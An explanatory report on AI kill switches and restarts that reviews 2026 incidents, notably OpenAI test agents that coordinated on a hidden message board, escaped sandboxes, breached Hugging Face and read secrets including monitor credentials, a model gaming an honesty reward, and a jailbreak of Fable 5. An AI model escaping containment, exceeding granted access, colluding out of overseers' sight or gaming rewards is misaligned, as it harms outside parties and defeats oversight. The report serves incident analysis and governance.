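Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough to run. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that they had followed the company's norms as they stood at the time. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

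The public statements do not show who is right, and neither side claims that the researchers had ordered a stop. Whichever side is right, other staff could hesitate to halt an expensive run if they are unsure what might get them dismissed.

A clause can reduce that fear by protecting every stop made in good faith, even if it proves unnecessary. It should also bar the employee's own managers from judging whether the stop was in good faith. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible model at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical disagreements. She also suggests that a representative could speak for the employee, who would stay anonymous. Even so, retaliation has occasionally happened at agencies that prohibit it.

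US whistleblower law is a weak substitute for protections in the stop clause itself. For employees of government contractors, it protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. A stop clause would still have to protect people who stop the system, because the proposal covers only disclosures.

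Anonymity conflicts with the need to check who is giving the order. An outsider might imitate an engineer's voice on the phone, or an agent might take over an employee's account. In CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence, any government official could write a message but only the National Security Agency could send it on, according to a 1979 description that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. A lab could divide the work similarly. The contact could check the employee's identity through a separate login and store the name where only investigators can see it. The training team would learn only that a valid order had arrived.

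Verifying a stop order should take seconds. If verification fails and a short halt would be harmless, the contact should stop the run anyway and investigate afterwards, because a false order would delay the run by only an hour or so. A forged restart order could put a dangerous system back into operation, so restarts justify a slower check, such as two people using separate physical keys.

### Why restarting should be harder

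A mistaken restart can repeat the incident, while stopping a research run unnecessarily wastes time. People also have more time to think once the system has stopped. Zvi Mowshowitz drew the same distinction in an older post, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He would have given each of four groups a "big red button" for emergencies, but required all four to approve a risky deployment or further development past a checkpoint. He argued that this rule would have prevented the fatal launch of the space shuttle Challenger, because its engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't veto it.

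OpenAI has since proposed a similar rule for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Three senior people review the document: the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

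Suppose each reviewer would wrongly approve 30% of dangerous restarts and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones. If all three must approve a restart and their mistakes are unrelated, the company allows only 2.7% of dangerous restarts but also blocks 27% of safe ones. That trade-off is reasonable after a serious incident. The real protection would be weaker, because reviewers who read the same document and work for the same chief executive are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

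A veto also needs a rule on who can override it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive the final decision on safeguards, and a restart clause should specify whether that includes overruling a veto. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions on whether its protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the final decision on resuming training to a board of technical experts and require a supermajority for consequential choices that might be irreversible. Such a board could handle a rare, serious incident, but a lab that halts several jobs a week could not convene it each time.

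### What a lab should show before restarting

The lab should secure the evidence before anyone repairs the system, because reinstalling a server or deleting temporary files can destroy the record of what the agent did. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which prevents later edits, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Staff should also save the exact version of the model, its permissions and the network logs.

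Next, the lab has to find the cause. OpenAI wants its researchers to use ablations, which remove one element of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, and resampling, which reruns the model from the same point to see how often the behaviour returns. If an agent broke out of its sandbox in 20 of 100 reruns, but in none of 100 after engineers removed a badly designed task, that would be good evidence that the task provoked the escape. It would not show that the sandbox is secure, since another task might provoke the agent to escape through the same hole.

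The lab must then test the fix. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can reinforce bad behaviour, and that a model may recognise a test and behave well only during it. Passing the test that caught the problem is therefore weak evidence that the fix works. The lab should also use tasks that weren't used to design the fix, and have a different team attack the repaired sandbox.

If the misaligned model wrote training data or graded other models' work, its influence could also persist in other models after the lab has fixed the original. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, a lab should be able to trace all such uses.

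A safety case brings these findings together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters for a restart because an argument that an agent is safe without internet access does not show that it is safe with access. The safety case should state what the agent may do, why the old failure will not recur, how monitors would catch a new one, and who would respond.

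Under OpenAI's guidelines, another member of the team writes a dissent report identifying holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Auditors need enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if somebody later finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The failure of any assumption in the safety case can therefore trigger another stop.

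These documents are still far from the standard of older industries. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that US nuclear regulators require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that full safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible, so a strict rule will probably mean long pauses.

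The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, which leaves out models that staff or customers are already using. The November post is broader and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Neither the training rules nor the reviews cover what a duty officer needs before she turns a customer's suspended agent back on, so a kill-switch clause must specify this.

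### Returning in stages

After the July breach, OpenAI first restored a limited and more secure way for models to run code, then decided on each job separately, giving priority to safety and alignment work. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that when the company resumed training on 1 October after another pause, it kept the models off the internet. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Checks before a restart may miss such flaws, but models without internet access have fewer ways to exploit them.

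A staged return limits the damage if the safety case is wrong. Suppose a service handles 100,000 sessions a day and an undetected fault causes harm in one session in 1,000. A full return would produce about 100 harmful sessions on the first day. If the company first restores 1% of the traffic, or 1,000 sessions a day, it can expect one harmful session a day. But it must wait long enough for the fault to appear before restoring more. After one day, there is a 37% chance that the fault has not yet caused harm. After three days, the chance falls to 5%.

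Restoring traffic gradually helps little if a single session could cause a catastrophe, or if the model behaves well until it has more freedom. In those cases the lab should restore permissions in stages. An agent might first read files without changing them, then make changes that a person approves, and regain network access last. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a new safety case before each expansion of permissions.

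### Does a hard restart discourage stopping?

If every stop leads to days of paperwork, staff may put off stopping. By the earlier formula, this could be rational as well as timid, because a slower restart makes the stop more expensive and so raises the chance of danger needed to justify it. If a pause costs $10,000 an hour and would prevent $10 million of damage, the threshold is 0.1% when the run can restart after an hour. If every restart needs a five-day review, the stop costs $1.2 million and the threshold rises to 12%. An engineer who sees a 5% chance of danger should therefore stop the run if it can restart after an hour, but let it continue if restarting requires the review.

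This is a strong objection to requiring a full safety case after every stop, but it doesn't justify easy restarts after real incidents. The lab can match the restart requirements to what it finds. If it clears false alarms within two hours and keeps the five-day review for confirmed incidents, the threshold falls to about 0.23%, because most weak alarms will stop the system for only two hours.

A quick restart route for false alarms may tempt staff to call a real incident a false alarm. To use it, they should have to identify the harmless cause, such as a scheduled security test. Failing to find anything wrong should not be enough. Two people should sign off on the restart, one of them from outside the team whose run was stopped. An automatic system may stop a run but should not be able to clear it to restart.

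Labs should also decide who does the work required for a restart. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the employee who ordered the halt might have to justify it in a report within the hour. That report should be a few lines on what the employee saw, and the training team should write the safety case. OpenAI wants to hold research leaders accountable for safety cases and incident responses in their performance reviews. This gives the leaders a reason to take safety seriously, but also a reason to avoid having an incident on record, so the reviews should not count a good-faith stop against anyone. To check whether its restart rules discourage people from stopping a run, a lab can add realistic test alarms to normal work and record how often staff stop the run.

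## What happened when AI systems had to be stopped?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped tests or training more than once in 2026. The best-documented case is from July, when agents taking an internal OpenAI test breached Hugging Face and spent about two days inside its systems. OpenAI published a technical report, and outside researchers studied how the agents behaved. Stopping the agents was slow, even though OpenAI owned the models, ran the test and employed the people who could have ended it.

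### Six weeks of warnings

Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing on record |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported agents scanning the research network | Nothing; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
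| 5 July | A software-download service had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | The service, which OpenAI rebuilt overnight; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had found an intruder in its systems | The intruder's access to Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity at OpenAI | Active runs of the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face realised that they were tracing the same stolen credentials | All new runs of the test, and outgoing network traffic from the research environment |
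| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI searched for other versions of the models involved | The whole model family, in several steps |

OpenAI missed some warning signs before the Hugging Face breach and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

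Employees had noticed the message board at least twice before the breach, in May and on 27 June. When the download service crashed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. OpenAI does not explain in its report why news of the earlier sightings had not reached them. Someone who knew about both sightings might have recognised the crash as a third sign of the same problem.

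Responders acted quickly on 5 July, but they dealt with the server and did not address the agents' behaviour. They took the service offline, saved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI in effect let its security tests resume on 7 July because it had closed the holes it knew about, but agents reached the internet through an undiscovered one shortly after midnight on 8 July.

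The restarted test also kept the tasks that had driven agents to look for another way to pass. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test, but OpenAI later found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. If the company had investigated the agents' motives before restarting, it might have removed those tasks, and fewer agents would have looked for another way to pass. Responders would have had to study the agents' reasoning to find those motives, but on 5 July they were looking for an intruder's traces on a server.

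### Who ended the attack?

Hugging Face cut the intruder off on 13 July without knowing who it was. The attack had involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

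The attack had already passed its peak by the time Hugging Face stopped it. The evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI and used AI models to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at almost the same moment, including those of every central coordinator the researchers had identified. The researchers could not find out why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because the agents were not finding what they wanted.

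Hugging Face's stop still prevented further losses, since agents were downloading its source code in the first hour of 13 July. But the company could protect only its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's download service, and used them to regain administrator access. Ending the earlier agents' runs alone would therefore not have been enough to prevent this.

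OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Under the paging rule OpenAI has since adopted, responders would have had to pause the test by 13:03, even if they had used all the time allowed for the alert and the review.

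OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

Nobody outside OpenAI has independently checked its account of how it responded. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's own response was outside the investigation's scope. Outsiders therefore know of the 27 June decision only from OpenAI, which has not published the responders' reasons. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its researchers acknowledge weighing the risk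 of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Shutting down every version

Responders took hours to stop the test and more than a week to stop the models. Early on 20 July, they closed 311 repositories that agents had used for messaging and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They then blocked the test from running.

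By 23 July, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal models behind most of the attack, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had overlooked because hardly anyone used it.

A training run saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and staff can copy each one or train it further. An order to "stop the model" is therefore incomplete without a list of its checkpoints and the models derived from them. In July the unnoticed version apparently did no harm. A clause should still require the developer to keep such a list before an emergency, because responders cannot easily tell from a lack of network activity that they have found every version.

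OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the breach. Only afterward did it begin adding triggers for misbehaving models, graded by severity, and clarifying who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return. Staff therefore appear to have improvised the July stops under a general plan that was not designed for agents of this kind.

### The other stops of 2026

The two labs' other stops were more deliberate. The table is based mainly on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and press reports of OpenAI's September pause. In reinforcement learning, an "environment" is a practice task with its own tools and scoring.

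| Stop | First sign | What the company stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A model in training wrote notes to a reviewer who did not exist | The training run, which it returned to an earlier checkpoint | Three days of training lost | Changes to the environments |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty environments outpaced the staff who vetted them | Changes to its production environments | About a month | New certification for every repaired environment |
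| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face breach, then signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, August | Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Ended by 31 August | Live monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |
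| Anthropic, August | The same incidents | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks for most | A new monitor; manual review for some |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs, better monitoring and no internet access |

OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had paused an internal model built for long tasks. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reported.

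#### OpenAI's summer pause

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused training for two weeks, but did not give the start or end date in its 18 August post, so outsiders cannot tell how soon the pause followed.

According to the same post, the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The monitoring continues after the pause ends, which suggests that OpenAI gained more than extra time from the pause. The company also tested whether its models would repeat the July behaviour. It gave them the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the breach, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, went after the targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra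 did so in none.

This result is encouraging, but OpenAI did not say in its post how many tests there were, and Astra may have recognised the setting as a trap. OpenAI published the result on 1 September, four days after restarting the largest run. That run was for future versions of Astra, which could behave differently.

#### Anthropic's less visible pauses

In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared and changed the training environments that had produced them. Unlike most systems, a model in training can be restored to a point before a problem began, if the lab notices soon enough. In this case, Anthropic lost only three days' work.

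The April freeze applied to changes to the training environments and did not necessarily halt every training run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments as faulty because they rewarded cheating or set tasks that did not work. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking.

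A later Anthropic experiment helps explain why such a freeze can matter. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment supports the view that faulty environments can produce dangerous agents, but training only on faulty environments is much harsher than a normal run, where they are a minority.

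Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. OpenAI's responders had made a similar mistake on 27 June. At both companies, the monitors worked but people misinterpreted the warnings.

The August pauses began with OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A tester had left internet access open by mistake. Days after Anthropic announced its findings, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing.

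At the time, outsiders had a misleading picture of which companies were slowing down and could not have compared their caution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, so some of them were probably already paused when it made that claim. The two statements may be compatible, since the first could have referred to Anthropic's overall pace.

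#### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's second big pause began on 20 September. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Detection was much faster than in July. A person was reviewing the incident within about 18 minutes, whereas responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the test on 19 July. The comparison somewhat overstates the new system's improvement, because the September incident involved one model with limited access, while the July alert came from agents that already controlled part of the network.

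OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences with teams of agents. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, the company said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The tests therefore exposed flaws that the summer's repairs had missed or introduced. OpenAI added that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a difficult route. METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in October, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

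Press accounts differ on how much of the pause the one escape explains. The Insider describes the pause alongside wider reports of agents going out of control. In some of these reports, agents exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites and found developers' access keys on the education department's site.

### Did a written clause set off any of these stops?

Of the stops that labs imposed on themselves, OpenAI's summer slowdown is the most clearly linked to a published clause. On 7 August the company said that its Astra model might have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, at which the company must halt, and paused some of the work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading lab committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason.

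The dates suggest that the clause did not cause the whole slowdown. OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra. It restarted the largest run before announcing on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. The clause allowed the restart if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by then. The framework probably raised the standard that OpenAI had to meet, but it never clearly forced a halt that managers would otherwise have refused. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

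The paging rule that OpenAI had published a month before the September pause could explain a quick stop of the run in which the model reached the internet. But the rule did not require the company to pause all its most capable models for 11 days, so someone chose to do that.

Anthropic presented its pauses as choices of safety over speed and cited no clause of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's two firm promises to delay depend on what rivals are doing, so an agent breaking into a stranger's computer would not trigger them. The policy also allows Anthropic to pause at any time, which permitted these pauses but did not require them.

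Decisions made this way can depend on public attention. Fortune (2026) notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at trillion-dollar valuations, and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Publicity doesn't explain every stop, since Anthropic's February and April stops came before the summer's scandals and the company described them in detail only in August. But those stops also served its commercial interests, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product. A stop is harder to make when it is expensive, mainly protects outsiders and attracts no attention, and the public record of 2026 contains no clear example of one.

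A kill-switch clause would not have guaranteed better decisions. On 27 June, it would have helped only if its triggers included behavior that OpenAI's staff had already established, such as network scanning or contact between agents that should have been isolated.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

These cases come from two wealthy companies that control their own models. Perez's incident study covers a much wider range of systems, from chatbots to driverless cars. He began with about 1,400 incidents and set the coding rules before two language models independently classified the incidents.

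The models had to determine whether anyone had stopped the system, whether a stop had been possible if nobody had, and what had been missing. The results narrow down as follows:

| Group of incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Kept for analysis | 1,213 |
| Somebody stopped the system | 241 |
| Nobody stopped it | 972 |
| Nobody stopped it, although a stop was possible | 632 |
| Of those, legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
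| Of those, technical means were missing | 126 |

When the harm was to information, money or society, the gap was usually a lack of authority, as when a fake video spreads and nobody has a clear right to order its removal. For physical harms, the gap was usually technical.

The study's most serious limit is that it contains only reported harms. A stop that comes early enough prevents the harm and usually leaves no report. Anthropic's February rollback would not appear in such a database, so the 80% figure overstates how often stopping fails. If there was one incident stopped before it did damage for every incident in the study, the share without a stop would fall from 80% to 40%. Nobody knows how many such cases there are. Incidents that nobody stopped can also stay hidden inside a company, as the agents' message board did for weeks, which biases the figure in the opposite direction.

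Perez's rule counts deepfakes as gaps in authority. A reader who disagrees would have to move 191 of the 506 cases to the technical column before it became the larger one. That is a lot of cases, but deepfakes are common enough in incident reports that the size of the majority is less certain than the finding that most cases are gaps in authority. The two language models could also share a bias, so their agreement does not show whether the rule is sensible.

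Among agentic systems, the technical means to stop the system were missing in 30 cases and the authority to stop it in 5. Thirteen of the 30 would have to be misclassified to reverse that result. But the group is small, and because it includes driverless cars and robots, it may be weak evidence about software agents in a lab.

Perez's count sorts missing stops only by whether people lacked the authority or the technical means to stop. The decision of 27 June fits neither category, because OpenAI had the authority to end its own test and could at least have stopped launching new runs. The count therefore cannot show how often people with both the authority and the means misread a warning.

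## Can a government order the stop?

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control law to take two leading AI models offline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

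### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

The order followed a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

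*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the order as a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

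Most of the evidence for this version comes from Anthropic's own tests. If it is right, withdrawing the two models deprived attackers of very little. The government could still reasonably worry that someone who had bypassed the filters once might do it again for something worse. Anthropic responds that it deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a minor bypass would let through only requests of that kind.

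Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It does not believe that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so it argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

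On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited number of organisations, Axios reported in *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this publicly, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day.

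By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. Whatever its legal merits, the order therefore led to a fix and several concessions.

### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein describes this case as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

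Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, although Perez calls it unpublished. The article examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also did not explain what military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

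The order's legality depends largely on whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends a question to Anthropic's servers and reads the answer, without receiving the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

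The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests another reply, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. The Harvard Law Review essay finds both replies strained. Export rules on releases to foreigners within the country exclude the compiled form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The letter restricted the models themselves and mentioned no category of answer.

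No court ruled on whether the government could order the stop. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. With no ruling against the order, a later administration could send another such letter.

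War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, blames the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials may have attempted a safety intervention with the only legal tool immediately available, which would explain why a concern about hacking became a ban on foreigners. The order was poorly matched to the danger because, as written, it would have let an American criminal keep using the same jailbreak. That gap closed only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality.

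A better process would include an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. But developers have an interest in low scores for their own products, so a government relying on the scale would need its own testers.

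Governments can also get companies to comply without an order. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request that same month, under protest. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. A request is less forceful than an order, but a company that agrees to one has no decision to appeal.

### What the law allows today

The European Union has the most developed rules. Article 14(4)(e) of its AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26(5) requires organisations that use such a system to suspend its use and inform its provider and the authorities if they have reason to consider that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU has enacted both duties, but they do not apply yet, and both rely on private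 parties to stop the system.

Under Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies many different products, to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, a process better suited to a dispute about safeguards than to an agent already running on a network outside its developer's control.

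Perez reads this as a power over whether a model can be on the market, which does not extend to interrupting a running system. The difference may be small in practice for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because withdrawing it from every European customer would mean no longer answering their requests. But a power over the market is poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally, like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face breach.

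The EU's Code of Practice addresses this more fully. Developers of general-purpose models can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, they must first make the risks acceptable, which can include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The company makes this judgement itself, as it does under the labs' own pledges, but a regulator reads its documentation.

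South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closest to a public kill switch. The responsible minister may recommend that providers of intelligent information services adopt an emergency shutdown mechanism, and anyone who receives an official request to activate it must comply unless they have good cause not to. But because the act only recommends installing the mechanism, a provider without one might cite its absence as good cause.

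Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement of any kind to stop a system or to make stopping possible:

- the EU's AI Act;
- California's AI Transparency Act;
- two sets of Chinese rules, on generative AI and on humanlike AI services;
- two Korean framework acts;
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

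There is even less law on emergencies than this short list suggests. Only the EU act, the Korean informatization act and the Vietnamese law deal with stopping a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or someone's right to use it. California's act, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, which has little to do with dangerous agents. Perez does not claim to have covered every country, and he left out laws on activities such as driving that happen to involve AI.

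No American AI law in the survey lets an official halt a running system. State laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to report and disclose. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 acknowledges the risks of frontier models and agents, but specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or prior approval of new models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, contains no stop provision.

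Officials have stopped AI systems under older laws. In Perez's incident study, government agencies ordered 58 of the 241 stops and courts ordered another 41. Together, these orders ended about 8% of the 1,213 incidents he analysed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. An agency can act quickly when it can suspend a permit the company needs, but an American developer needs no permit to release a language model.

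### What lawmakers have proposed

The American proposals combine a duty on companies to be able to stop their models with a power for officials to order a stop, though either could exist without the other.

| Proposal | Who must be able to stop | Who could order a stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 1047 | Developers of very expensive models; operators of large computing clusters | No official directly, though the attorney general could ask a court | Governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
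| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with costly models and large revenue from them | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not enacted; still in a House committee in late November |
| California expert panel's advice | Developers | State officials, if a company refuses to contain a system | Advice to the governor, without legal force |

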